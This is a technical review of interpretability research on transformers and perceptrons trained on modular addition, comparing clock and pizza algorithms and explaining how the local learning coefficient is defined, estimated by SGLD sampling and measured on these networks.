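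A network's architecture makes one label more likely but doesn't determine it. Zhong and colleagues followed the trend to wider networks by training transformers with a width of 1,024 and fully learned attention. After several tries they got one with q = 0.156 and s = 0.995, a pizza on both measures. They also tracked one network with learned attention through training and saw a pizza-like pattern that appeared early and gradually faded.

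In their introduction they describe sharp transitions between the two algorithms, but when they discuss the runs they describe a continuous change and suggest that hybrids exist, with some circles working as clocks and others as pizzas. The network in which Nanda and colleagues found the clock could be such a hybrid, since its attention heads multiply at only two of its five frequencies. Gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance each give one number for the whole network, so neither can distinguish a hybrid from a network in which every circle is halfway between clock and pizza.

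### One abstract algorithm

McCracken and colleagues argue that all of these networks carry out one abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The original theorem says that a number's remainders on division by factors with no common divisor determine the number. In addition modulo 91, which is 7 × 13, an answer that leaves a remainder of 3 on division by 7 must be one of 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 on division by 13, it must be one of 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both lists, so the answer is 10. Evenly spaced sets like these are called cosets.

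A wave with frequency 7 repeats every 13 numbers when the modulus is 91, so a hidden unit that follows this wave responds to a whole coset. A prime modulus has only approximate cosets of this kind. Model A has a circle with frequency 15, whose wave repeats every 59/15, or about 3.93, numbers. A unit on this circle that responds strongly to the number a therefore also responds strongly to a + 4 and a − 4. Each frequency narrows the answer down to such a set, and adding the logits from several frequencies picks out the number the sets share.

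The evidence comes from fitting formulas to hidden units. McCracken and colleagues trained multilayer perceptrons and transformers with one to four layers, using many combinations of learning rate and weight decay and ten random starts for each. In the first layer, the input to nearly every unit was close to a wave in a plus a wave in b. When they replaced the units with the fitted formulas, the networks stayed fully accurate over a large part of the range of these settings. Perceptrons needed only such sums in every layer, while transformers also needed waves in a + b from the second layer on.

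The link to the theorem itself is looser. In networks trained with a modulus of 66, frequencies that give exact cosets were more common than others. But in 100,000 perceptrons trained with a modulus of 91, all frequencies were about equally common, whether or not they shared a factor with 91.

The clock and the pizza could still be different under this account. McCracken and colleagues say that very different clock or pizza circuits can compute the same features, and compare this to a search algorithm that one programmer writes with a linked list and another with a queue. Both logit formulas contain the factor cos(w(a + b − c)), and the abstract algorithm describes little more than the effect of adding several such factors. Two networks could share this algorithm but differ in implementation, and so in loss geometry.

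### Simple neurons, discs and tori

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues go further and argue that clock and pizza networks also share the same internal representation. Their argument starts from what they call a simple neuron, a hidden unit whose input before the ReLU is

cos(wa + φ_L) + cos(wb + φ_R).

The phases φ_L and φ_R say where on the circle the unit responds most strongly to each number. The sum can be rewritten as a product:

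2 cos((w(a − b) + φ_L − φ_R)/2) · cos((w(a + b) + φ_L + φ_R)/2).

The first factor depends on a − b and on the gap between the phases. If φ_L = φ_R in every unit, as in a pizza network, this factor is the same for all units, so they are all inactive on the same antipodal pairs. If the gap varies from unit to unit, different units are inactive on different pairs, so later layers always receive some signal from the circle.

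Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that the space these inputs occupy depends on whether the phases are equal. With equal phases, two coordinates describe the inputs to all the units at one frequency. These are cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb, twice the coordinates of the midpoint, so the p² pairs fill a disc. Without equal phases, describing the inputs takes all four of cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. The pairs then lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one circle for a and another for b. Adding the two circles' coordinates maps the torus onto the disc.

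In their description, a clock network has added the angles by the end of attention, so all the pairs lie on a single circle, each at the angle w(a + b). They note that this cannot happen under the theorem's conditions. But the theorem assumes that each unit's input is a wave in a plus a wave in b, and cos(w(a + b) + φ) is not such a sum. The theorem therefore excludes the clock by assumption, and the case against it depends on how well simple neurons describe trained networks.

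Their definition of a clock is also stricter than that of Nanda and colleagues, in whose network attention had not finished adding the angles at three of the five frequencies. Showing that attention doesn't produce a clean circle counts more against the idealised clock of Zhong and colleagues than against the claim that a network computes cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) somewhere before its output.

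### What trained networks look like inside

The most direct evidence comes from Models A and B, which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded. In each, they applied principal component analysis to the inputs of the units that share one frequency. In both networks, the first two components explained more than 99% of the variance, and the pairs formed a disc. For simple neurons, this means the gap between a unit's two phases varies by only about 11 degrees across units. In a perceptron that concatenates the two embeddings, four components each explained about a quarter of the variance, as the theorem predicts for a torus.

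Model B's units also respond more weakly as a and b get further apart. Zhong and colleagues had treated this kind of dependence, measured in the logits, as the distinguishing sign of the pizza algorithm.

The disc in Model B seems at first to conflict with its distance irrelevance of 0.85. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that because the output weights are fixed, any dependence on a − b in the hidden units must carry over to the logits. But contributions from different parts of a network can cancel, as in the main network of Yip and colleagues, where waves at double the main frequency offset much of the pizza's dependence on a − b. The same could be true of Model B, which would make it a disc network with clock-like logits.

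Model B's low gradient symmetricity is also compatible with a disc. Principal component analysis shows where the 3,481 pairs lie, whereas a gradient measures the effect of moving one embedding while the other stays fixed. That move takes the network away from those pairs and also changes its attention shares, so two networks can place every pair at the same point and still respond to it differently. The analysis also covers only one frequency in each network, so other circles in Model B may be less disc-like.

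This difference matters for loss geometry because embeddings are weights, and their gradients are part of how the logits respond when the weights change. So showing that two networks have the same disc doesn't show that the loss has the same shape around them.

For a larger sample, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained four kinds of one-hidden-layer network: transformers with constant attention, transformers with learned attention, perceptrons that add the embeddings, and perceptrons that concatenate them. According to the appendix, they trained 703 of each, though the main text can be read as 703 in total. For every hidden unit, they recorded the input pair (a, b) that activates it most. If the unit's two phases are equal, this pair lies on the line a = b. The pairs cluster near that line in the adding perceptrons and both kinds of transformer, but are widely spread in the concatenating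 perceptrons.

They also trained 100 networks of each kind at depths of one, two and three layers, and computed Betti numbers, which count a shape's connected pieces, loops and enclosed voids. A disc has Betti numbers (1, 0, 0), a circle (1, 1, 0) and a torus (1, 2, 1). In the first layer, the adding perceptrons and both kinds of transformer mostly gave discs, while the concatenating perceptrons gave tori. In later layers, both kinds of transformer moved from discs towards circles in almost the same way.

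Betti numbers are a coarse test. Any single piece without holes has the numbers (1, 0, 0), however stretched or uneven it is. The method also misses small holes. It classified some sets of logits as discs, but every one that the researchers checked by hand had a small hole. The results are good evidence that learned attention rarely produces a clean circle before the perceptron, but they can't show that two networks use their discs in the same way.

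### How different the two kinds of transformer are

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to compare the architectures. This statistic is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. The table gives their results for several measurements, including the two that Zhong and colleagues use to label networks.

| Measurement | Constant vs learned attention | Constant attention vs adding perceptron | Learned attention vs concatenating perceptron |
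|---|---|---|---|
| Pair that activates a unit most | 0.034 | 0.097 | 0.172 |
| Centre of a unit's activity | 0.021 | 0.058 | 0.195 |
| Distance of the most activating pair from a = b | 0.071 | 0.303 | 0.570 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.208 | 0.753 | 1.099 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.775 | 1.273 | 1.236 |

The paper gives two versions of the first two values in the column for constant and learned attention. They are 0.0237 and 0.0181 in the caption under the plots, but 0.0338 and 0.0210 in an appendix table for the same distributions, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The conclusion is the same with either pair, because the two kinds of transformer are still closer to each other than any other two architectures are.

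Every difference in the table is statistically significant, but the tests on the units' activity use 20,000 sampled points for each architecture, enough to detect very small differences, so the sizes of the differences are more informative. The two kinds of transformer are nearly alike in the location of their units' activity but not in gradient symmetricity, where the difference is listed as very strong in the paper's table. The paper nevertheless describes the two in its text as very close under all metrics.

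The researchers also conclude from these results that both kinds of transformer are far from vector addition. This is hard to reconcile with the main argument that both produce the same disc as vector addition. The statistic may explain part of the conflict. An adding perceptron has a gradient symmetricity of exactly 1 on every triple, and the MMD can be large when one distribution is that narrow, even if the other is nearby. Similarly, the value of 0.775 shows that the distributions differ clearly, but it doesn't measure how far apart typical networks are. The researchers also report that neither measure always distinguishes the two architectures.

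A more basic problem is that these comparisons are between architectures, while Zhong and colleagues label individual runs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat learned attention as the clock architecture, but a network with learned attention can be a pizza by Zhong and colleagues' measures. In the larger sample, these networks cover a wide range on both measures. An average over them may therefore mix clocks, pizzas and hybrids, which could make it look closer to the pizza architecture than an average over clocks alone. A direct test would select the runs with low s and high q and check whether their hidden units still form a disc. So far, the published check covers one such run, Model B.

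The training settings also differ. Zhong and colleagues used a weight decay of 2 and trained on all the training pairs at once. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used batches of 59 pairs and much weaker weight penalties, which differed 25-fold between their two kinds of transformer. The gap between the architectures could therefore reflect differences in training as well as in attention, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' sample may contain fewer clocks than the original sweep.

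They do find traces of the clock. In networks with learned attention, some first-layer units combine a simple neuron with a wave in a + b, which they interpret as attention acting as a weak nonlinearity. In a workshop abstract, *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, the same group (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues) writes that both architectures contain pizza-like units in the first layer and clock-like terms in later layers and the logits. This claim is weaker than saying that the two are identical, because it allows networks to differ in how much of each they contain.

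### Pizza-like behaviour in the original clock network

The ellipses that Fuentes and colleagues found in Nanda and colleagues' network are also relevant to this dispute. Ideal multiplication would turn a tiny circle into another circle, but the pizza formula would turn it into an ellipse twice as long as it is wide. The formula keeps the midpoint's distance from the centre and doubles its angle, so lengths along the radius stay the same and lengths perpendicular to it double. Fuentes and colleagues measured median length-to-width ratios of 2.06, 2.27, 1.87, 2.61 and 2.28 at frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. All five are closer to the pizza's ratio of 2 than to the clock's ratio of 1, including those at frequencies 35 and 52, where attention heads do multiply.

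The pizza algorithm only partly explains the regions where the output went round in the opposite direction. At frequency 14, they all lie close to the line of antipodal pairs, where the pizza algorithm is least reliable. At frequency 42, they cover more than a fifth of the points tested, which neither formula predicts. An ellipse with a ratio near 2 could have other causes, and the test covers only the perceptron's contribution to the logits. Still, the standard example of a clock network behaves locally more like a pizza network than its label suggests.

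### What the labels can support

Later papers have not settled the question. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) cites Zhong and colleagues for the existence of several algorithms and McCracken and colleagues for a framework that unifies them, without choosing between the two. *Attacking the Representation Manifold*, a study of how to fool modular addition networks, starts from the unified account and describes the algorithm as a map from a torus to a circle, as Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues do. But every network that gives a and b a circle each and ends with a circle for their sum computes some version of that map, so networks agree at this level of description largely because they perform the same task.

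The evidence fits a continuum better than two separate algorithms. Networks differ measurably in how symmetrically they treat the two embeddings and in how much their logits depend on a − b. These differences change gradually with the attention rate, one network can combine both kinds of circle, and the two best-known clock networks both have pizza-like features. The labels "clock" and "pizza" are still useful, but it is safer to use them as names for the ends of a scale.

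Whether clocks and pizzas are different algorithms affects what a test of loss geometry can show. If a geometric measure gives the same reading for both, that counts against the stronger claim that the loss around a network reveals its algorithm, but only if the algorithms are different. If clocks and pizzas are degrees of one mechanism, there was no difference of algorithm to find. Different readings would also be ambiguous, because the networks' logits differ too.

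A better test would check whether a geometric measure correlates with the two scores themselves, without a cutoff, among networks with the same architecture and training settings. Networks with learned attention vary enough on both scores to make this possible. Comparing perceptrons that add their input embeddings with those that concatenate them gives a sharper contrast, since the first form discs and the second form tori, but concatenation also changes the number of weights.

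## The local learning coefficient and how it is estimated

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) introduced the local learning coefficient (LLC), which Cullen and colleagues use to compare basins. Lau, Furman and colleagues adapted the LLC from a quantity that Sumio Watanabe, the founder of singular learning theory, had defined for a whole model.

### Volume scaling

Let w* be a local minimum of the loss L, and take a ball around w* in which no point has a lower loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of the weights in that ball whose loss is within ε of L(w*). As ε shrinks towards zero,

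V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the LLC, m is a positive whole number called the multiplicity, and c is a constant. When m = 1, halving the tolerance ε divides the volume by 2^λ, so specifying weights that meet the stricter tolerance takes about λ more bits. A low λ means many nearby weight settings stay nearly optimal.

The table shows how the exponent depends on the loss function, using four simple examples. Its last two columns give the share of weights between −1 and 1 whose loss is below ε.

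| Loss | λ | m | Share, ε = 10⁻⁴ | Share, ε = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 1 | 0.0079% | 0.000079% |
| w₁², with w₂ free | 1/2 | 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| w₁²w₂² | 1/2 | 2 | 5.6% | 0.79% |
| w⁴ | 1/4 | 1 | 10% | 3.2% |

For w₁² + w₂², the low-loss region is a disc of radius √ε, with area πε. For w₁², it is a strip of width 2√ε, because w₂ can take any value. For w⁴, it is an interval of length 2ε^(1/4). For w₁²w₂², it is a cross along the two axes, with arms that widen towards the centre. Its area is 4√ε(1 − ½ log ε), which explains the logarithm in the general formula. The logarithm matters at any measurable tolerance. Fitting a plain power of ε to the two shares for w₁²w₂² would give an exponent of 0.43 instead of 0.5.

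λ can also be computed algebraically, by changing variables so that the loss becomes a product of even powers u_j^(2k_j) and the volume element becomes a product of powers u_j^(h_j), up to smooth positive factors. Then λ is the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j), and m is the number of variables that attain it. Three of the four losses already have this form, with every h_j = 0. For the fourth, w₁² + w₂², substituting w₁ = u and w₂ = uv gives the loss u²(1 + v²) and the volume element |u| du dv, so λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1.

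Suitable changes of variables exist for every analytic loss, but finding them is very hard. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, give what they believe is the first algorithm that always finds the exact learning coefficient for a polynomial in two variables. Modular addition networks have thousands of weights, so researchers mostly have to estimate the coefficient.

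The size of the ball can also affect λ. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes that enlarging the ball can never raise λ, because the most degenerate minimum inside it determines the exponent. For the loss w₁²w₂⁴, a small ball around (0, 1) gives λ = 1/2, but a ball large enough to reach the line w₂ = 0 gives λ = 1/4.

### Parameter counts and changes of coordinates

In a regular model, different weights always give different predictions, and the loss curves upwards in every direction around its minimum. The low-loss region is an ellipsoid with d axes, where d is the number of weights, and the length of each axis is proportional to √ε. Its volume is therefore proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ is d/2. Steeper curvature makes the ellipsoid smaller, which changes c but not λ.

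Neural networks are singular, meaning that some changes to their weights don't change their predictions. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) gives several examples. If a ReLU unit never activates on the data, its outgoing weights can take any value. If two units have the same incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters. Provided the directions don't interact, a direction in which the loss stays constant adds nothing to λ, and one in which it rises as a fourth power adds ¼ instead of the ½ added by a quadratic rise. So λ falls below d/2, and people often read 2λ as an effective number of parameters.

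The LLC also stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates. Lau and colleagues prove this by noting that such a change stretches volumes near w* by a factor between two positive constants, so V(ε) in the new coordinates is within constant factors of V(ε) in the old ones. Constant factors don't affect λ or m. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones therefore changes the curvature of the loss but not the LLC.

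Because of this invariance, the LLC can miss differences in width. A valley and another a hundred times narrower have the same LLC if their volumes shrink at the same rate. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) instead estimates the local volume itself, which depends on the width.

### The place of λ in the free energy

In Bayesian learning, the local free energy says how much posterior probability a neighbourhood of w* receives. With n training examples, an average training loss L_n and a prior density φ, it is

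F = −log ∫ exp(−n L_n(w)) φ(w) dw ≈ n L_n(w*) + λ log n,

where the integral runs over the neighbourhood and lower F means more probability. The next term is −(m − 1) log log n. The λ log n term comes straight from volume scaling: exp(−nL_n) is negligible except where the loss is within roughly 1/n of its minimum, and the volume of that region is proportional to n^(−λ) when m = 1.

Suppose two basins have the same loss but their LLCs differ by 1. With 10,000 examples, the basin with the lower LLC is about 10,000 times more probable, ignoring constants. Now suppose its loss is higher by 0.001. At 1,000 examples, the extra loss lowers its relative log probability by 1 and the lower LLC raises it by 6.9, so it is still the more probable basin. At 10,000 examples, these effects are 10 and 9.2, so it becomes the less probable one. The older Bayesian information criterion uses a complexity penalty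 of (d/2) log n, where d is the number of parameters. This is correct for regular models but too large for singular ones.

These results hold for independent samples as n grows, but a modular addition task has at most p² distinct examples, and gradient descent isn't Bayesian sampling. Cullen and colleagues therefore use the LLC to describe the loss on a fixed dataset, and they separate the question of which basin is preferred under the theory from when training reaches it. The geometric definition is enough for comparing mechanisms.

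### Estimating the LLC by sampling

Measuring V(ε) directly is hopeless with thousands of weights. Lau and colleagues instead disturb the trained weights at random, in a controlled way, and see how much the loss rises. Their estimator is

λ̂ = nβ (average sampled loss − L_n(w*)), with β = 1/log n.

The samples should follow a density proportional to exp(−nβ L_n(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²), where β is the inverse temperature and γ is the localisation strength.

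1. Start at the trained weights w* and compute the loss over the whole dataset.
2. Draw a small batch of examples, with average loss L_B, and change the weights by (η/2)[−nβ ∇L_B(w) + γ(w* − w)] plus Gaussian noise of variance η in each weight, where η is the step size.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and record the batch losses. Discard the early part of the run, known as burn-in, during which the loss is still rising.
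4. Average the remaining losses, subtract the starting loss and multiply by nβ.

The second step is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). The noise pushes the weights away from the minimum, while the gradient pushes them downhill and the γ term pulls them towards w*. If the γ term is weak, each direction in which the loss is quadratic eventually adds an average of 1/(2nβ) to the excess loss, however steep it is, because the weights move less far in steeper directions. A quartic direction adds 1/(4nβ) and a flat one adds nothing. Multiplying by nβ gives their contributions to λ, which are ½, ¼ and 0.

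For the full table of addition modulo 113, n = 12,769 and nβ is about 1,350, so an average rise in loss of 0.1 would give an estimate of 135. For a network trained on 30% of the table, nβ is about 464 if n counts only the training pairs. At these finite values, the choice of n can change the estimate, even though it appears not to matter in the limiting formula.

### What the settings do

The localisation term keeps the sampler near w*, but it also affects the answer. In a direction where the loss has curvature h (its second derivative), the estimator's expected contribution is

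½ · nβh / (nβh + γ).

With nβ = 1,350 and γ = 1, a direction with curvature 0.1 adds 0.496 to the estimate, one with curvature 0.001 adds 0.29, and one with curvature 0.00001 adds 0.007. Each adds exactly ½ to the true LLC. So the estimator mostly counts directions with curvature well above γ/(nβ). It also loses some of the LLC's invariance, because rescaling the weights changes the curvatures but not γ.

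Cullen and colleagues repeatedly estimated the LLC of one trained modular addition network and found that changing only γ and the step size moved the estimate by orders of magnitude. The relationship between γ and the estimate was log-linear. They conclude that exact comparisons with theoretical values are difficult, and that comparisons between networks need the same sampler settings.

Raising nβ keeps the samples closer to the minimum and reduces the bias from finite temperature, but the sampler then explores less and its estimates get noisier. If nβ is too low, the sampler can move into other basins. The multiplicity m also biases the estimate, lowering its expected value by roughly (m − 1)/log(nβ). At nβ = 1,350 and m = 2, this bias is 0.14, which matters for a toy loss but not for a network with an LLC in the hundreds.

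Lau and colleagues regard the step size as the most important setting. If it is too small, the weights don't spread out fully in the time available and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors inflate the estimate or make the run diverge. They recommend checking that the recorded loss has stopped rising, because even a slow rise can mean a serious underestimate.

Another problem is that the LLC estimate can be negative when w* isn't a minimum, because the sampler can then reach points with lower loss than w*. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) works out the estimate for a linear loss with gradient g. In the notation used here, it is −(nβ)²|g|²/γ. With nβ = 1,350, γ = 1 and a gradient of length 0.01, the estimate is −182, even though the loss has no curvature.

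This is a concern for modular addition because training with weight decay ends where the decay balances the remaining slope of the cross-entropy loss, not at a minimum of that loss. The size of the error depends on how steep the slope is.

Cai uses an alternative estimator, (nβ)² times the variance of the sampled losses, which doesn't require subtracting a starting loss. A slope in the loss still distorts the estimate, but upwards. The choice of batch also adds noise. Halfway through training on handwritten digits, this noise made up an estimated 77.5% of the raw variance. Cai removes it by evaluating several batches at each sampled point. On modular addition, researchers can avoid most of this noise by computing the loss on every input pair.

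### How accurate the samplers are

Deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices with no nonlinear step between them, are the main test of the estimates' accuracy because theory gives their exact LLCs. Lau and colleagues' estimates agreed well with theory in networks of up to 100 million weights. But the researchers took the lowest LLC among all solutions as the true value, and other solutions can have higher LLCs.

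Hitchcock and Hoogland constructed solutions whose LLC they could calculate, then tested five samplers on them. At the most degenerate solutions, plain SGLD came close to the true value only at step sizes where a significant fraction of runs diverged. A version with RMSProp preconditioning, which adapts the step size to each weight's recent gradients, was accurate over a wider range. Its failures were also easier to detect. On an attention head in a small language model, where no exact value is available, it returned invalid numbers when the step size was too large, while plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong estimates.

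The errors also depend on the geometry being measured. In the smaller networks where Hitchcock and Hoogland could compare typical and degenerate solutions, plain SGLD gave accurate estimates at typical solutions but underestimated the coefficient at the most degenerate ones. The RMSProp version systematically overestimated it at typical solutions. Either error would tend to exaggerate the gap between a more degenerate network and a less degenerate one.

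Many applications only need the estimates to rank networks correctly, so Hitchcock and Hoogland also counted how often they ranked two networks in the right order. In the larger networks, the adaptive samplers ranked well over a wider range of step sizes, including some too small to give accurate values. But the networks they ranked differed in depth and width, and ranking two modular addition networks of the same size could be much harder.

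Deep linear networks also lack some kinds of degeneracy. Their LLC is always half the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of solutions, as it is for w₁². For w⁴ that rule would give ½ instead of ¼, so success on this benchmark is little evidence that an estimator handles such cases. No theory guarantees that the samplers converge. The usual proofs assume limits on how fast the gradient can grow, and Hitchcock and Hoogland show that deep linear networks with two or more layers exceed those limits.

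Choosing the settings still depends partly on judgement. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), which uses the same kind of sampling for a related measurement, swept over step size, nβ and γ and inspected the loss traces to identify healthy runs. It leaves the robustness of this procedure to future work.

### What one number can show about a mechanism

Even a perfect estimate of the LLC would not identify a network's mechanism, because different losses can have the same LLC. For example, the losses w₁² and w₁²w₂² both have λ = 1/2. So do the solutions (1, 0) and (0, 0) of the model u·v·x discussed earlier, although the loss has a different shape near each one. Equal LLCs would therefore not show that a clock network and a pizza network work in the same way.

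A difference in LLC would not show that two networks work differently. For example, suppose a linear network with two 2 × 2 matrices, eight weights in all, has to output zero for every input. It computes this function by the same two multiplications whether the first matrix is zero and the second is the identity, or both matrices are zero. In the first case, the loss rises quadratically in the four weights of the first matrix, and λ = 2. In the second, the formula for deep linear networks gives λ = 3/2.

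The LLC also depends on how a model represents its functions. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has a single weight w and outputs w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The identity has an LLC of 1/2 and the lookup table has an LLC of 1/16, although the table is far more complicated by ordinary standards. A lower LLC for an algorithm in one kind of network would therefore mean that this architecture has more ways of nearly implementing it, not that the algorithm is simpler in general.

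A difference in LLC between clock and pizza networks is evidence about mechanism only if nothing else explains it, and training settings alone can shift the LLC. When Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on the same data with different settings, a higher learning rate, smaller batches and more momentum each lowered the estimated LLC. They therefore recommend comparing estimates only between models that share a context, with one factor varying at a time.

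The direction of any gap between clocks and pizzas should also stay the same under reasonable changes to γ, nβ and the step size, since a gap that appears at only one setting may come from the sampler. Overlap between the two groups is evidence against the claim that loss geometry reveals the algorithm only if the estimates are precise enough to detect a real gap. Repeated runs on the same network show how much of the spread is sampling noise, but not whether the sampler has the same bias for both kinds of network.

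## Learning coefficients measured on modular-addition networks

At least three studies have estimated the LLC of modular addition networks, all of them to compare memorising with generalising. No published study appears to compare the LLCs of networks labelled as clocks and pizzas. The existing results are still relevant to that comparison because they show how much LLC estimates vary between networks that generalise, and which other properties of a network affect the estimates.

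### Growth with the modulus

Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob published the first estimates in 2023, in *investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, a write-up of a weekend hackathon project. Their network embeds the two numbers, passes each embedding through its own linear map to the hidden layer, adds the results and applies GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU. A final linear layer produces p logits, where p is the modulus. They used five primes as moduli and, for each prime, averaged the estimates over five separately trained networks.

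For these generalising networks, the average estimate increased almost exactly linearly with p, as theory predicts. The slope was about twice the predicted value for a network with a single circuit (the units and weights that handle one frequency). Panickssery and Vaintrob suggest that the sampler explores weights that keep at least two circuits intact, an explanation they proposed after seeing the result. They report agreement with theory only for suitable sampler settings. Because those settings alone can change an estimate by orders of magnitude, the linear trend is stronger evidence than the slope.

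To measure memorisation on a task where no network could generalise, the researchers filled a p × p table with random answers, except that (a, b) and (b, a) had the same answer. They trained networks of the same design on 80% of the table, with p set to multiples of 5 up to 40. Up to p = 25, the estimated learning coefficient grew quadratically with p and, apart from a constant offset, almost equalled the number of answers the network had to store. The quadratic fit was worse for larger tables, which the networks may have been too small to memorise fully, since the number of answers grows with p² and the number of weights only in proportion to p.

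The memorising networks had higher estimates than the generalising ones, but the two groups differed in task as well as mechanism. The sizes at which Panickssery and Vaintrob most trust the memorising results also overlap with their primes only between 23 and 25. The difference in growth rates is therefore more convincing than the gap at any particular size.

Vaintrob explains both growth rates informally in a later post, *efficiency spectra and bucket of circuits cartoons*. He treats a network as a collection of circuits and takes the learning coefficient of each to be its complexity divided by the amount it lowers the loss. Storing one answer adds little complexity but lowers the loss on only one of the p² pairs, so the ratio is proportional to p². A circuit that works on a circle has a higher complexity that grows with p, but it lowers the loss on every pair, so its ratio is proportional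 to p.

This account ignores constant factors. Clock and pizza circuits both work on a circle and help with nearly every pair, so both have ratios proportional to p. Any difference between them would be in the constant factors, so the growth rates that clearly separate memorising from generalising would not reveal it.

### Networks with different numbers of circuits

Panickssery and Vaintrob's networks learned between four and seven circuits at the largest prime they used, yet all the estimates of the local learning coefficient (LLC) were within about 10% of each other. If each circuit added the same amount to the LLC, a network with seven circuits would have an estimate 75% higher than a network with four.

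They explain this by treating the low-loss region as a union of sets. Suppose any one circuit, or any small group of them, is enough for a low loss. Each circuit then has a set of weights where it stays intact while the other circuits change freely. These sets cross at the trained weights, and adding another set of the same kind makes the region larger without changing the exponent. For example, the loss w₁²w₂² is lowest along two crossing lines but has the same LLC as w₁², which is lowest along one. If the network needed both circuits, the loss would be more like w₁² + w₂², and the LLC would be 1.

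Panickssery and Vaintrob acknowledge a weakness in this explanation. A network with several circuits usually has a much lower loss than its separate circuits would suggest, so losing some of them raises the loss. The increase could be larger for pizzas than for clocks, because a pizza circuit fails on nearly antipodal pairs and other circles have to cover them. The number of circuits might therefore affect the LLC of a pizza network more than that of a clock network, but nobody has tested this.

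Panickssery and Vaintrob also expect the LLC to be independent of the number of circuits only under moderate regularisation. Strong regularisation keeps the circuits small, and their simple statistical model then predicts that the LLC grows with the number of circuits. With very weak regularisation, the LLC estimate breaks down. Zhong and colleagues trained their clock and pizza networks with a strong weight decay of 2, so the 10% result may not apply to them.

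### A formula for quadratic networks

Cullen and colleagues calculated LLCs exactly for a simpler network without embeddings or attention. Its input has 2p entries, with a 1 in the first half marking a, a 1 in the second half marking b, and zeros elsewhere. Its K hidden units square their inputs. Training minimizes the squared error between the network's p outputs and a target that is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others, after subtracting averages over the training pairs.

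Each hidden unit has 2p incoming weights and p outgoing ones. Multiplying the incoming weights by s and dividing the outgoing ones by s² leaves the outputs unchanged, so 3p − 1 directions remain that can affect them. If the units are in general position, meaning roughly that no unit's directions duplicate those of the others, the whole network has K(3p − 1) such directions. The loss rises quadratically along each, which gives

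λ = K(3p − 1)/2.

Cullen and colleagues use this as a reference value for the late stage of training, when the network has learned useful features. For the earlier memorising stage, they assume that the incoming weights stay at their random starting values and training adjusts only the outgoing weights. Each output is then a linear regression on the hidden units, and λ is p/2 times the number of linearly independent hidden units. They place that number between 2p − 1 and K. The table gives the results for the network in their main experiment, with p = 53 and K = 1,024.

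| Solution | Formula | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Late stage, all weights free | K(3p − 1)/2 | 80,896 |
| Memorising, incoming weights frozen, lower bound | p(2p − 1)/2 | 2,782.5 |
| Memorising, incoming weights frozen, upper bound | pK/2 | 27,136 |

Cullen and colleagues describe grokking as a move to a basin with a lower LLC, but here the late-stage value is about three times the upper bound for memorising. The frozen memorising network has an LLC of 27,136, equal to that upper bound, because its 1,024 random hidden units are almost certain to be linearly independent on the training pairs. They are almost certain to be independent because squaring a sum of random weights produces a separate product for each pair (a, b).

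The expected order could still hold if the trained network uses fewer units than it has. Cullen and colleagues note that if only K_eff of the units are active and distinct, K_eff replaces K in the formula, but they don't measure K_eff in any trained network. The late-stage LLC falls below 27,136 when K_eff is 343 or less, about a third of the units, and below 2,782.5 when K_eff is 35 or less.

They also find that the final LLC grows in proportion to K, and infer that a wide network isn't just a small one with redundant units added. For this to be consistent with the lower late-stage LLC, the number of distinct units would have to keep growing with K but stay below about a third of it.

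The other reason the values aren't comparable is that the memorising formula treats all but the outgoing weights as frozen, while the late-stage formula counts changes to all the weights. A sampler disturbs all the weights, so it wouldn't measure the memorising formula's value even in a network that had only memorised. The late-stage formula also gives 80,896 for a memorising solution in general position.

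The value 80,896 is also too high for the experiments. In their standard set-up, Cullen and colleagues train on 40% of the table, or about 1,120 pairs. Each pair has 53 outputs, so the loss depends on the weights only through about 59,500 numbers. At a solution with zero loss, the loss can therefore rise quadratically in at most 59,500 independent directions, which would give an LLC of at most about 29,800. The formula exceeds this limit because its derivation represents each output by a matrix and assumes that every entry matters. Some entries pair one value of a with another, but no input contains two values of a, so these entries do not matter.

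The evidence that generalising solutions have lower LLCs than memorising ones comes from Cullen and colleagues' measurements, not from the formulas. The researchers describe the late-stage value as a generic reference that trained networks may fall below.

### LLC curves during training

Cullen and colleagues trained 100 networks with p = 53 and K = 1,024 from different random starts and estimated the LLC repeatedly during training, using only the training pairs. Training accuracy was near perfect early on. The average LLC rose to a peak before the networks generalised, then fell as accuracy on unseen pairs rose sharply. It kept falling after accuracy levelled off, then plateaued. They found similar curves with other primes, widths, learning rates and weight decays.

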